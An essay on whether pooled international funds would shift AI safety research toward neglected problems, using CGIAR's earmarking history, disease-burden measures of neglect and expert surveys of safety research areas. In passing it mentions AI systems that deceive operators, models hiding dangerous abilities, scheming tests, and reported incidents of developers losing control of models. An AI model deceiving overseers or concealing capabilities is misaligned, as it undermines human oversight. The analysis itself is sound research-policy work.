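# Whether pooled international funds would change what AI safety research studies

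## What a pooled research fund is, and what it would mean to shift a field

A pooled research fund combines money from several donors and spends it by joint decision. Governments and foundations have funded crop research this way since the 1970s and vaccine development since 2017. More recently, a few smaller funds have begun to do the same for AI safety research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and how to notice when they do not. One argument for a larger international fund is that it might not only increase the amount of research but also support work on problems that companies and single donors pass over. However, a committee that answers to many donors may instead settle on topics that all of them already know.

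### Pooled, earmarked and merely coordinated money

The United Nations, which runs dozens of pooled funds for aid, agreed on a definition of them in 2015. According to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Inter-agency pooled funds*, donors to such a fund mix their contributions in one account, reserve none of the money for a particular UN agency, and leave the choice of projects to a joint governing body. A shared programme for which each agency collects its own money does not qualify. The institution that holds the money need not choose the projects. The World Bank holds the money of 26 large international funds, which paid out $10.1 billion in fiscal 2024. The Bank's *Understanding Financial Intermediary Funds* (2024) describes it as only a service provider to these funds. Each fund's independent governing body makes the decisions, and the Bank transfers money on its instructions.

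A donor that pools its money gives up the link between its own contribution and any particular grant. The receiving body may spend core money, also called unrestricted money, on any part of its agreed programme. Earmarked or restricted money must go to a topic, project, place or institution that the donor has named. Eichenauer and Reinsberg (2017), in *What determines earmarked funding to international development organizations?*, coded more than 100,000 earmarked aid projects from 1990 to 2012. For a body as broad as the UN, they count maternal health as a soft earmark and the delivery of basic health kits to rural children as a strict one. They also found that earmarked aid went to the same countries as the aid that donors ran themselves, although donors had claimed to use the two differently. An earmarked trust fund can therefore amount to a donor's own programme run by another body's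 staff. Edwards (2023), in *Does the World Bank have too many trust funds?*, noted that many of the World Bank's 360 or so trust funds have only one donor.

Donors direct every pool to some extent by choosing which one to join, which is presumably why the United Nations (2025) describes its own pooled funds as "loosely earmarked". Those funds took in $2.8 billion in 2023, 13% less than the year before. Donors have also tightened their control over UN funding as a whole. MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations, estimates that the earmarked share rose from about 51% in 2010 to 61% in 2023. A government that pays into an AI safety fund has already picked AI safety. Its contribution still counts as core money if the fund may spend it on any safety topic, but the joint decision can move money only among those topics, and if the fund's charter names a single technique,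 there is almost nothing left to decide.

Coordinated national calls look like pooling to applicants. European research agencies often issue a joint call and rank all the proposals in one list, but each agency then pays only the applicants from its own country. Officials call this a virtual common pot. In a real common pot, according to ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds*, a guide for European research partnerships, agencies must accept joint decisions "irrespective of nationality or place of residence", so they may end up paying foreign researchers.

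*Joint programming in European science and technology policy* (Hünermund and Licht, 2016) gives an example in which four countries each contribute enough for two grants, and six international consortia, ranked by quality, apply. A real pot of eight grants pays for the best three proposals. In a virtual pot, the top proposal has two partners from country B and uses up B's budget. The second-ranked proposal also needs a grant from B, so it gets nothing, and the money goes to the third and the fifth. About 80% of European joint programmes used virtual pots. In one of these, a 33-country programme for small firms called Eurostars, each job that the grants created cost 27% more than it would have under a real pot. Under a virtual pot, specialists in a neglected research problem can likewise lose out because their compatriots have already used up the national budget.

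A single large donor can do much of what a pooled fund can, such as taking a long view, paying for work that others leave out, and changing course quickly. Unlike a pooled fund, it needs nobody's agreement, but this difference shrinks when one member supplies most of the pool's money. A ten-member fund that gets nine-tenths of its money from one member may behave like a single donor, regardless of its charter.

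A fund can also be pooled in name while most of its money is earmarked. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, has a trust fund with one channel for core money and another for money that donors assign to particular programmes. CGIAR describes both as pooled. In its 2026 budget, CGIAR (2025) planned to pass $177.0 million through these channels to its research programmes. Donors had earmarked $92.5 million of that, or 52%. The joint decision covered the other $84.5 million, and a fixed budget for the genebanks, which conserve crop varieties, came out of that first. In accounting terms the money is fully pooled, because the financial reports no longer separate it by donor once it reaches a research centre.

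The 52% figure may overstate donors' control, because CGIAR combines earmarked and core money to reach a target budget for each programme. If it wants to spend $20 million on a programme and donors have earmarked $12 million, it can add $8 million of core money and spend the total it would have chosen anyway. Earmarks change the allocation only when they exceed a programme's target or leave too little core money to bring other programmes up to theirs.

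### Three levels at which a shift can occur

People who say that a fund shifted a field may mean that the fund's grants have changed, that the researchers it pays now do different work, or that the field as a whole now does different work. Each claim needs its own counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the fund.

The grant list is the easiest evidence to read but also the weakest. It has to be compared with the grants the same donors would have made separately. Their earlier grants can be used to estimate these, provided their priorities were not already changing.

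A fund's grants don't determine everything its recipients study, because researchers have other income and some freedom over their time. They may use a new grant to pay for work that an older grant would have covered, then spend the older grant on something else. They may also describe their existing work in the terms of the new call. Measuring the fund's effect on their research as a whole means comparing it with what they would have studied without the award. Evaluators can't observe that, so they usually compare recipients with applicants who narrowly missed an award. Virtual common pots allow a better comparison. As Hünermund and Licht explain, the economists who evaluated Eurostars could compare winning firms with closely ranked firms that lost only because their country's money had run out.

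The field includes everyone else: other funders, researchers whom the fund turned down, and students choosing a speciality. Measuring the fund's effect on the field means comparing the field with how it would have developed without the fund, which nobody can observe. Analysts can instead look at similar topics that the fund did not enter, or at the same topic before and after the fund entered it. Both methods are weak if funders tend to enter topics that are already growing.

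Displacement, which is other money leaving a topic because the fund has entered it, can make the change in the field smaller than the change at the second of these levels. As an invented example, suppose that a field spends $100 million a year, $8 million of it on a neglected topic, and that a new fund adds $20 million and gives half of it to that topic. Of that $10 million, $4 million pays for work the recipients would have done anyway. They spend the money this frees on their usual subjects, so their work on the topic grows by only $6 million. Then a foundation that had been giving the topic $3 million sees that it is well funded and moves that money elsewhere in the field. The topic ends with $11 million out of $120 million, so its share of the field has risen from 8% to about 9%.

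It is hard to measure how much pooled funding displaces other funding. Hünermund and Licht warn that governments in a real common pot may cut their national funding and rely on their partners' contributions. Eichenauer and Reinsberg cite an earlier analysis in which earmarked aid came on top of other aid, though they think the question still needs study donor by donor. Wadsworth (2016), in *Brief history of the CGIAR Fund*, reports that CGIAR's annual spending rose by 68% after it set up its fund, to $1.1 billion in 2014, while the money that donors gave outside the fund stayed near $500 million a year. These figures suggest growth without displacement, but Wadsworth, who was executive secretary of the fund's council, wrote that there was no counterfactual evidence that the fund caused the growth. He also suspected that donors had put money into the fund's most restricted channel that they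 might otherwise have given to its common part. Such displacement within the fund would not appear in the total.

A fund can also draw other donors' money into a topic. The World Bank's *The CGIAR at 31* (2003) found that other donors treated the Bank's leadership and money as a seal of approval for CGIAR, which gave them the confidence to keep investing. A fund with similar standing could shift more research than its own budget pays for, toward good topics or poor ones.

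### Four funds with a record

Donors founded CGIAR in 1971 to raise food production in poor countries, building on four research centres that the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations had supported. It reported revenue of $1,050 million for 2024, about a third of which came through the pooled part of its trust fund. The main funders sit on its System Council, which sets priorities for the unearmarked money. Mendes (2025), in *Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)*, recommended a seat for every funder whose weighted contributions pass a threshold, with earmarked and bilateral money counting toward that threshold.

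Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017 to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases that offer companies little profit. CEPI sought $3.5 billion for its 2022 to 2026 plan. Independent experts outnumber investors on its board.

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, has bought vaccines for lower-income countries since 2000 and helped those countries deliver them. In June 2025, donors pledged more than $9 billion for its next five years. Donor and recipient governments, UN agencies, the Gates Foundation, vaccine makers and independent members have seats on its board.

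The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria started in 2002 and finances prevention and treatment. In November 2025, donors pledged $11.34 billion for its next three-year cycle. Donors hold half the votes on its board, and the countries and communities that use the money hold the other half.

CGIAR and CEPI pay for research and development. Gavi mainly buys vaccines and the Global Fund mainly pays for disease programmes, so these two are indirect evidence. Their history helps show how donors behave once they share a budget, but it provides almost no evidence about whether scientists change what they study.

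### Who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests for dangerous abilities, and methods for monitoring and restraining systems that may misbehave. AI companies employ many of the people who do this work and control the models and computing power that much of it needs, but they do not report comparable figures for what they spend on it. Among philanthropies, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, opened a call for technical safety research in February 2025 with a budget of about $40 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, said in October 2025 that it would commit a combined $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience". Governments pay mostly through national institutes. Britain put an initial £100 million into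 the body that became its AI Security Institute, which leads the Alignment Project, a joint fund that began in July 2025 with about £15 million.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a reason to expect too little spending on AI safety. A company bears the cost of its safety measures, while the benefits spread to everyone, so each company or country is tempted to wait for the others to pay. This argument supports spending more in total, but it does not identify which topics are underfunded. Companies already have commercial reasons to fund safety work that makes their products more reliable, so the shortage is more likely to be in work that gives no single company an advantage.

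### Steering and entrenchment

The steering hypothesis is that a pooled fund moves researchers toward neglected problems. Its members can see which problems they have collectively left out, and core funding lets them pay for that work without any one donor having to defend the choice alone. The entrenchment hypothesis is that the fund's selection process gives more money and standing to topics that are already well supported, because those topics have the most applicants, reviewers and supporters among the donors.

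A fund that steers its field should spend its core money on priorities that other donors have left short, while one that entrenches existing priorities should spend it in roughly the same proportions as other donors do. Among recipients, steering would show up as people leaving an established topic for a neglected one more often than near-miss applicants do, and staying there after the grant ends. It would be evidence of entrenchment if most winners were already well funded for the same work. Across the field, steering should increase a neglected topic's share while other funders maintain or increase their contributions. Under entrenchment, money and people should grow more concentrated than in comparable fields without such a fund.

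A fund might fill gaps on its own list while displacement undoes the effect elsewhere, and a fund that is small compared with company spending might have no visible effect on the field under either hypothesis. Concentration can also be justified, since a heavily funded topic may still deserve more money and an obscure one may be obscure because it offers little chance of progress. Distinguishing steering from entrenchment therefore requires an independent measure of neglect as well as a count of grants.

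## What makes a research problem neglected

People who call a research problem neglected may mean that it gets few researchers or little money, that its funding is small relative to the harm it causes, or that one more grant would do more good there than elsewhere. A problem can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. In the invented figures below, each of three diseases is the most neglected by a different definition.

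| Disease | Research money per year | Healthy years lost per year | Money per healthy year lost | Healthy years that another $1 million would save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 million | 10,000 | $500 | 10 |
| B | $20 million | 200,000 | $100 | 40 |
| C | $60 million | 300,000 | $200 | 300 |

Disease A gets the least money, and Disease B gets the least per healthy year lost to it. Disease C already gets the most money, but its researchers have a promising method and not enough money to pursue it, so the next $1 million does more good there than it would for A or B.

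The last two columns are more closely related than they look. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a disease removes the same fraction of its harm, and call that fraction the disease's tractability. The harm that a small extra grant prevents is then roughly proportional to

harm × tractability ÷ money already spent.

If all diseases were equally tractable, this formula would rank them in the same order as spending per healthy year lost. In the example, C is 15 times as tractable as B. An extra million dollars would do more good on C than on B until spending on C reached $450 million a year.

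A fund choosing its next grant needs to know the marginal value of more research on a problem, but estimating that requires forecasting what the research will achieve. Money, papers and past harm are much easier to count, so most published measures of neglect rely on them.

### Why a topic may only look neglected

A research problem is neglected when it has fewer researchers than it needs. Researchers avoid some topics because they find them dull or expect little credit for them, but such a topic isn't neglected if three specialists can do all the work worth doing on it. A fashionable topic with hundreds of researchers may still be neglected if it needs thousands.

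Other topics get little money because nobody knows how to make progress on them. From outside, these can be hard to tell apart from topics that merely lack a paying customer. Sleeping sickness, for example, was a problem that researchers could solve, but the lack of a market kept companies away. In the late 1990s, doctors still treated it with an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. The maker of a safer drug had ended production in 1995 because sales brought in no profit. *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (Anderson, 2026) describes how a non-profit developer, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, later worked with the drug company Sanofi on a cure that patients take as a single dose of tablets. The Democratic Republic of the Congo registered the cure in June 2026.

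Counts of papers and public grants also miss companies' unpublished research. A fund that relied on these counts might pay for work that a company has already done. But outsiders can make little use of unpublished results, so a topic can be well studied inside a few companies and neglected everywhere else. Paying to repeat the work publicly may then be worthwhile, though the benefit would come from publishing the results rather than discovering them.

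### Comparing research with disease burden

Health researchers usually measure neglect by comparing the research on a disease with the burden it causes. They measure burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which combine the years people lose by dying early with the years they live in poor health. In the 1990s, the Global Forum for Health Research popularised the "10/90 gap", the claim that only 10% of the world's health research money went to the diseases behind 90% of its burden. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (2020) notes that critics dispute the figure but that many later studies have confirmed a large imbalance. The philosopher Philip Kitcher and his collaborators proposed the fair-share principle, which holds that, tractability aside, each disease should get research money in proportion to the suffering it causes.

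Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind. In *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, they used a language model to match 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 with 16 groups of diseases. They compared each group's share of the papers with its share of the global disease burden, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Cancers, neurological disorders and digestive diseases had a larger share of the papers than of the burden, while cardiovascular diseases, respiratory infections and the disorders of mothers and newborns had a smaller one.

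The overall mismatch between research and disease burden fell by about half between 1999 and 2019 because communicable diseases came to cause a smaller share of the world's ill health. The division of papers among diseases hardly changed. When Schmallenbach and colleagues held research at its 1999 distribution and let only the burden change, the mismatch fell almost exactly as it had in reality. When they let only research change, it didn't fall at all. Allowing ten years for research to catch up didn't change the result, and papers that acknowledged funding followed the burden no better than papers that did not.

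A topic's ratio of research to harm can rise because the harm has declined, even if no researcher has changed subject. Anyone evaluating a fund therefore has to report the amount of research and the amount of harm separately.

A large enough shock can change what researchers study. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis, a group that includes COVID-19, accounted for 3% of disease-specific papers in 2019 and 12% to 14% in the next two years, according to Schmallenbach and colleagues. The group's share of the disease burden rose from about 8% to 16% over the same period.

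An earlier study, *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans and colleagues, 2014), compared disease burden in 2004 with papers published in 2005. Burden explained none of the distribution of research. Cancers again had too many papers for their burden, and respiratory infections and newborn conditions had too few. The two studies used different disease categories and methods, so their agreement on these groups is fairly good evidence that the imbalance is real.

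Whether a problem counts as neglected, however, depends on whose burden is measured. *A comparison between health research output and burden of disease* found that in Palestinian papers from 2000 to 2015, cancer was among the most under-studied conditions relative to local burden, while infectious diseases were among the most over-studied. An international fund that used global figures would have moved Palestinian researchers away from what their own population needed.

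Whether a problem looks neglected depends just as much on which budget is counted. In *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* (2026), Wang reports two seemingly contradictory analyses. Kitcher and a co-author measured malaria and tuberculosis against the world's total health research budget and concluded that both got far less than their fair share. Stuckler and colleagues looked only at the World Health Organization's budget and found that 87% went to infectious diseases, which caused less than 15% of global deaths and burden. They called this a misalignment. Both sets of figures can be right. If other funders leave infectious diseases short, an international body that fills the gap will, and should, have a lopsided budget. A pooled fund's grants therefore need to be judged against what all funders together spend on each topic.

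### Counting the money: G-FINDER

G-FINDER, an annual survey of funders and developers, has tracked spending on new drugs, vaccines, diagnostic tests and other products for neglected diseases since 2007. The Gates Foundation has paid for the survey from the start (Our World in Data, *Funding for technology*, 2026) and is also one of the funders it tracks.

Worldwide spending on research and development for neglected diseases was $4.17 billion in 2023, according to Impact Global Health's *G-FINDER 2024 Executive summary* (2025). HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis received 80% of the money that went to specific diseases and about two-thirds of the total. These three have received the most funding in every year of the survey, though their order has varied. Leprosy and snakebite had record funding in 2023, but yaws and trachoma, which cause disfigurement and blindness, got almost nothing. Total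 spending fell by nearly $97 million in 2024, the third annual fall in a row, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa*.

The 80% share shows that funding is concentrated, but it doesn't show that the other diseases are neglected relative to their harm, because HIV, malaria and tuberculosis also kill far more people than yaws does. An analyst has to compare each disease's burden with its funding and then ask what researchers could do with more money.

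The G-FINDER survey's list of neglected diseases consists of diseases that mainly affect poorer countries and for which companies have too little reason to develop products. A disease can stay on the list while receiving hundreds of millions of dollars. The organisation behind the survey, then called Policy Cures Research, acknowledged in *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024) that growing industry investment strained this definition and that it had no good measure of how much funding would be enough. The survey also leaves out research on health systems and on how to deliver existing treatments, because it covers only research on products, so a shortage of either would not appear in its totals.

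Some campaigners instead measure neglect against a spending target. At the United Nations in 2023, countries agreed to spend $5 billion a year on tuberculosis research. TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) uses the G-FINDER figure of $806 million for 2023, or 16% of the target. The Stop TB Partnership's *2024 TB Research Funding Trends Report Launched* (2024) puts funding at 24% of the target. Tuberculosis is one of the three best-funded neglected diseases, yet by either count it receives less than a quarter of its target. However, the target came out of a negotiation, and the two counts differ by about $400 million a year, roughly half the G-FINDER figure.

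### What burden leaves out

Burden measures such as DALY totals don't show whether research would help or be worth its cost. Wang distinguishes intractable problems, where scientists lack the knowledge or materials to make headway, from tractable problems that may still be poor choices because the work costs too much for its likely benefit. Some cancer research with radioactive drugs, for example, has clear next steps but needs very expensive materials.

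Totals also don't show how harm is distributed. In 2019, back and neck pain caused 3.37% of global DALYs, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%. If both were equally tractable, the fair-share principle would give them nearly equal research budgets, even though back pain, unlike malaria and tuberculosis, does not kill people. Another philosopher, Joseph Millum, would give extra weight to the worst off, which requires deciding how much. Wang's main objection is that burden statistics assign each loss to a disease rather than to deeper causes such as poverty or poor housing, which makes biomedical research look more urgent than public health research on the same illnesses.

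For AI, the most important thing that measures of disease burden leave out is harm that has not happened yet. A virus that has never caused an epidemic has almost no burden, however dangerous it is, so CEPI could not have chosen its target diseases by DALYs alone. People who work on pandemic preparedness often count missing defences instead. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 2.0* lists the tests, treatments and vaccines available for each priority pathogen. For 2024 it recorded six new diagnostic tests and one new treatment but no new vaccine for the pathogens on its original list. Seven vaccines entered the first phase of human trials, and only one moved on to the third. Counting defences works for viruses because experts broadly agree on what a defence consists of, but there is no such agreement about defences against an AI system that deceives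 its operators.

### Estimating future harm from AI

The harms that worry AI safety researchers most, such as people losing control of a powerful AI system, have not occurred on a catastrophic scale. Measuring a problem's burden by past incidents would therefore favour problems that are already visible, such as fraud. Expert judgement about future harm is the closest available substitute.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts to judge how severe and how likely 24 AI risks would be between 2025 and 2030. They used the Delphi method, which collects judgements over several rounds to find where experts agree and disagree (MIT Sloan). The experts considered one future in which companies and governments carry on as they are and another in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Even in the second, the experts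 gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Five were above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

If the 24 risks were independent, those answers would imply a more than 70% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The risks surely overlap, which lowers the figure, and people also tend to overstate small probabilities when they rate a long list one item at a time. The ratings are probably more useful for ordering the risks than for estimating expected harm. Some contributing authors also sat on the expert panel and, according to the paper, may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI.

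Using a ranking of risks to choose research topics also requires estimating how far each line of research would reduce each risk, and experts disagree about that too. Better methods for detecting deception in AI models might reduce several of the 24 risks a little, while no technical method is likely to do much about unemployment.

### Asking experts which research matters

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Fifty-three replied between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated only the areas they knew, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), and each area received about five ratings on average.

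Respondents to a survey by O'Brien and colleagues rated two statements about each research area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

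Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second, followed by tests for deception and scheming, monitoring of AI agents, and tests of hacking ability. Machine learning theory scored near the bottom. Several security topics scored high on importance but low on tractability. Controlling access to models, for example, averaged 4.75 for importance and only 2.75 for tractability, perhaps because $10 million is too little to make much difference.

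The exact order is not very reliable. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had answered "neutral", the area would have dropped from first place to sixth. Four of the top five areas received only three or four ratings per question. Two of the 15 areas that O'Brien and colleagues list as most promising also score below the paper's own minimum of 4 for tractability.

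The survey comes close to measuring marginal value because its questions are about what additional money would do. But they don't cover how much work is already under way, and respondents may have had very different ideas about that. The five-point scale also compresses large differences. In the example of the three diseases, the next $1 million does 30 times as much good on C as on A, but averages on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most a factor of five. Respondents also couldn't use the scale to indicate that research might do harm. One worried that work on forecasting new abilities could also help developers build more capable systems, which might cancel out its benefit to safety.

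The way the survey found its experts is more troubling for anyone looking for neglected problems. O'Brien and colleagues used published overviews of the field to find and invite people who had written key papers in each area. The survey was anonymous, so they couldn't check whether people favoured their own subjects. They also dropped 29 areas that fewer than three people had rated on either question. Areas with few specialists were presumably the most likely to be dropped, so the ranking may leave out some topics that are neglected in the simplest sense. Grant committees that draw their reviewers from established fields face a similar problem.

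### Setting the ratings beside the work already done

To judge whether a promising problem is neglected, a funder needs a count of existing work. The same institute had published one the year before. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Delaney, Guest and Williams, sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Because companies may keep some work secret, the paper also considers their commercial incentives to study each topic. It found few or no papers, and weak incentives, in three areas: the safety of many AI systems interacting with each other, the deliberate creation of misaligned models for study, and the design of systems that are safe from the outset.

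The two sources agree most on interactions between AI systems. Companies had published little on the subject, and every area that O'Brien and colleagues listed under it ranked in their top 30. This makes it the best-supported candidate for a neglected problem, at least as of early 2025.

It is harder to tell whether tests for dangerous abilities are neglected. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas involve such tests, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these areas still get too little money for their importance. But they also report that leading AI companies, non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes already do this work, and that Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for tests of AI agents. Of the 31 respondents who favoured these areas, five said that a lack of funding for talented people was the main obstacle. Without figures for what funders already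 spend, this is only weak evidence of a shortage. The case is stronger for tests that look for abilities a model hides. Developers may prefer to understate what their models can do if a stronger result would bring more regulation, so they have a reason to leave this work undone.

Consensus statements are of limited help in identifying neglected problems. The Singapore Consensus, which researchers from several countries drew up in 2025, divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. The International AI Safety Report of the same year, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, reviews the evidence on risks and ways of reducing them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither ranks research directions. Almost any safety project fits somewhere in the Singapore Consensus, so a fund could follow it and still spend all its money on the most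 crowded topics. Such documents do show which topics experts from different countries will endorse together, which an international fund needs to know for other reasons.

All these lists go out of date quickly. When O'Brien and colleagues published their survey in May 2025, they noted that new problems had emerged since it closed in March, including those that came with models trained to reason at length before answering. Funding had changed too. Open Philanthropy's $40 million call, which closed in April, covered 21 research areas, including experiments on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* says that developers lost control of advanced models in several incidents after a survey of national security professionals closed, and that these would surely have influenced the answers. G-FINDER takes about a year to publish its figures, which matters less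 for malaria than it would for AI. An AI safety fund that set its priorities for five years at a time, as CEPI does, would be working from an obsolete list for most of that period.

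## CGIAR and the effect of earmarking

CGIAR has funded research from pooled money for more than fifty years. Over that time, its donors came to earmark most of their contributions, and its scientists expanded their work from mainly crop yields to a much wider set of topics. Critics of earmarking blame the donors for the change in topics. Defenders of the wider agenda answer that independent experts had recommended it.

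### From filling gaps to matching

CGIAR began with a narrow purpose, which a former chairman described as increasing "the pile of rice on the plates of food-short consumers". Each donor could choose which centres to support. An independent panel of scientists, the Technical Advisory Committee, recommended how much each centre, programme and activity should receive, and also monitored budgets and reviewed the centres' work. The World Bank's 2003 evaluation calls the Bank the system's "donor of last resort". The Bank compared the committee's priorities with what other donors had given and used its contribution, all of it core money, to make up the differences.

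Alston, Pardey and Rao (2020), in *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research*, estimate that unrestricted ("core") money made up about three-quarters of CGIAR's funding until the early 1980s. Its share then fell, slowly at first, to about half in 2000 and a third in 2010.

After a funding crisis in 1993–94, the World Bank stopped filling funding gaps and began to match other donors' contributions, whether or not the work they funded was a priority for CGIAR as a whole. CGIAR also redefined its agreed agenda to include projects that the Technical Advisory Committee had ranked lower, partly to accommodate the donors funding them and partly to encourage the centres to raise more money.

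A small example shows how much the choice between the two rules matters. Topics A and B each need 50. Donors earmark 40 for A and 10 for B, and the pool holds another 50.

| Rule and situation | Donors give A / B | Pool gives A / B | Total for A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, pool of 50 | 40 / 10 | 40 / 10 | 80 / 20 |
| Gap-filling, pool of 50 | 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 | 50 / 50 |
| Gap-filling, pool of 30 | 40 / 10 | 0 / 30 | 40 / 40 |
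| Gap-filling, pool of 30, after donors leave B | 50 / 0 | 0 / 30 | 50 / 30 |

Under matching, topic A gets 30 more than it needs and topic B gets 30 less. Gap-filling gives both exactly what they need from the same total.

If the pool shrinks to 30, its managers spend all of it on B, and each topic has 40. The donors who were giving 10 to B notice that the pool pays for most of it, so they move their 10 to A. B falls from 40 to 30, and the managers can't restore it because they have no money in A to move. With a pool of 50, they could have offset the donors' move by shifting the 10 they were spending on A to B. A gap-filling fund can therefore offset its donors' preferences only while it still has money in the topics they prefer. A fund for AI safety would probably start without any such money, because most of the funding in the popular topics would belong to companies.

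Matching also gives centres more reason to look for grants, because each grant brings in some of the Bank's money. The example leaves out this advantage, which was relevant in 1994 because CGIAR was short of money. But extra fundraising is a slow way to help a neglected topic. If donors kept preferring A to B by four to one, total spending would have to reach 250 before B got the 50 it needs.

The Bank's switch to matching can explain only part of what happened next, because the Bank gave only about a seventh of CGIAR's budget in 2001 ($50 million of $359 million).

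### The World Bank's 2003 evaluation

The Bank's Operations Evaluation Department, which reports to the Bank's board rather than its managers, published a critical review of CGIAR in 2003. According to the review, the earmarked share of CGIAR's funding rose from 36% to 57% between 1992 and 2001, mostly after 1998. Over the same period, total funding fell by 1.8% a year in real terms. Spending on research to raise farm productivity, such as plant breeding, fell by 6.5% a year, or about 45% over the nine years. Spending on policy research and on protecting the environment grew by 3.1% a year, or about a third in all.

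The World Bank's evaluators concluded that individual donors had taken over much of the Technical Advisory Committee's influence. Nearly everyone they consulted agreed that earmarking was distorting research priorities. Each centre had to raise its own money for whatever issue was prominent at the time, and scientists spent time negotiating with donors instead of doing long-term research.

Donors varied widely in how much of their funding they earmarked. In 2001 the World Bank earmarked none of its contribution, Canada 31%, Britain 95% and the European Commission 96%. The World Bank, the United States and Japan supplied about 60% of the core money that paid for the centres' overheads, gene banks and longer research programmes. The United States already earmarked 43% of its contribution and Japan 50%, and any further earmarking by one of the three would have left less for this work.

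The evaluators gave several reasons why donors had turned away from plant breeding. Voters in some donor countries had come to think badly of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops in the 1960s and 1970s, and later of biotechnology. Environmental campaigning grew, especially after the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. Many poor countries had also let their research institutes decline, so donors paid CGIAR's centres to do local work those institutes would otherwise have done.

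The Bank's managers agreed that earmarked projects had drawn some centres away from their core programmes, but they thought it too sweeping to say that CGIAR had become less focused. They said CGIAR had taken up the management of soil, water and forests 12 to 15 years earlier because several panels of outside experts had urged it to, and that donors and client countries had supported the decision. That would mean CGIAR chose the wider agenda between about 1988 and 1991, before the Bank began matching and before most of the rise in earmarking.

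The two sides disagreed less about the need for environmental research than it seemed. The evaluators wrote that intensive farming had put real pressure on soils and water and that CGIAR had been right to respond. They objected mainly to small, local projects that national institutes could have run. The Bank's executive directors added that a donor who insists on work in Africa is restricting its money but may be directing it to where the need is greatest.

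The evaluators' 6.5% rate of decline in productivity research is also too uncertain to rely on heavily, though such research probably did shrink in the 1990s. According to figures compiled by Alston and colleagues, CGIAR spent an average of $500 million a year from 1992 to 1996, at 2016 prices, with 36% going to raising productivity. From 2002 to 2005 it spent $509 million a year, with 34% going to productivity. Annual spending on productivity therefore fell from about $180 million to $173 million. At the evaluators' rate, however, it would have been nearly 40% below the 1992–96 average by 2001. Both calculations rest on CGIAR's own financial reports. They can both be right if productivity research recovered sharply after 2001, or if CGIAR changed how it classified its spending. Alston and colleagues warn that accounting changes make a consistent series hard to build.

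### The three windows of the 2010 Fund

The evaluators recommended that the Bank give up matching and that donors return to core money. CGIAR's next big attempt at this was the CGIAR Fund, set up in 2010. The original plan was for a single account, which a council of donors would spend on a shared set of research programmes. According to Wadsworth's *Brief history of the CGIAR Fund*, this account became Window 1, and donors asked for two more before the Fund opened.

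Some donors wanted to show which programmes they were supporting, in some cases because their money came from a forestry or health budget rather than an agricultural one. CGIAR created Window 2 for them, where a donor could assign its contribution to a named research programme. It created Window 3 for donors that wanted to keep supporting particular centres, for historical or geopolitical reasons, and still qualify for a seat on the Fund's council. The planners expected these donors to give their chosen centres core funding for a few years and then move to the other windows. Instead, donors used Window 3 to pay for individual projects under side agreements, and they reacted strongly to any suggestion of closing it.

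Window 1's share of the Fund's receipts fell from 66% in 2011 to 22% in 2015, while Window 3's share rose from 16% to 55%. In dollars, Window 1 fell from roughly $250 million to $120 million. The 2011 figures for Window 1 are slightly inflated because two annual World Bank payments of $50 million each arrived that year. Without the extra payment, Window 1's share would have started at about 61%, so the decline is still very large.

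Only some of the decline came from donors who wanted more control. Canada and Sweden cut their Window 1 contributions by about a third because of tight budgets at home and, in Canada's case, a weaker currency. The World Bank cut its contribution by 36% in 2015. Britain moved a large part of its money from Window 1 to selected programmes after an independent review of how well each was performing. This was earmarking, but a careful research committee might have done the same after reading that review.

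Since 2001, some donors had moved away from earmarking and others toward it. Britain, which had earmarked almost everything in 2001, paid into the new Fund mainly through Window 1. The United States and Japan, which had been two of the three main sources of core money, now gave mostly through Window 3. A fund's planners therefore can't assume that donors will keep giving the way they did when they joined.

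#### Filling gaps with too little money

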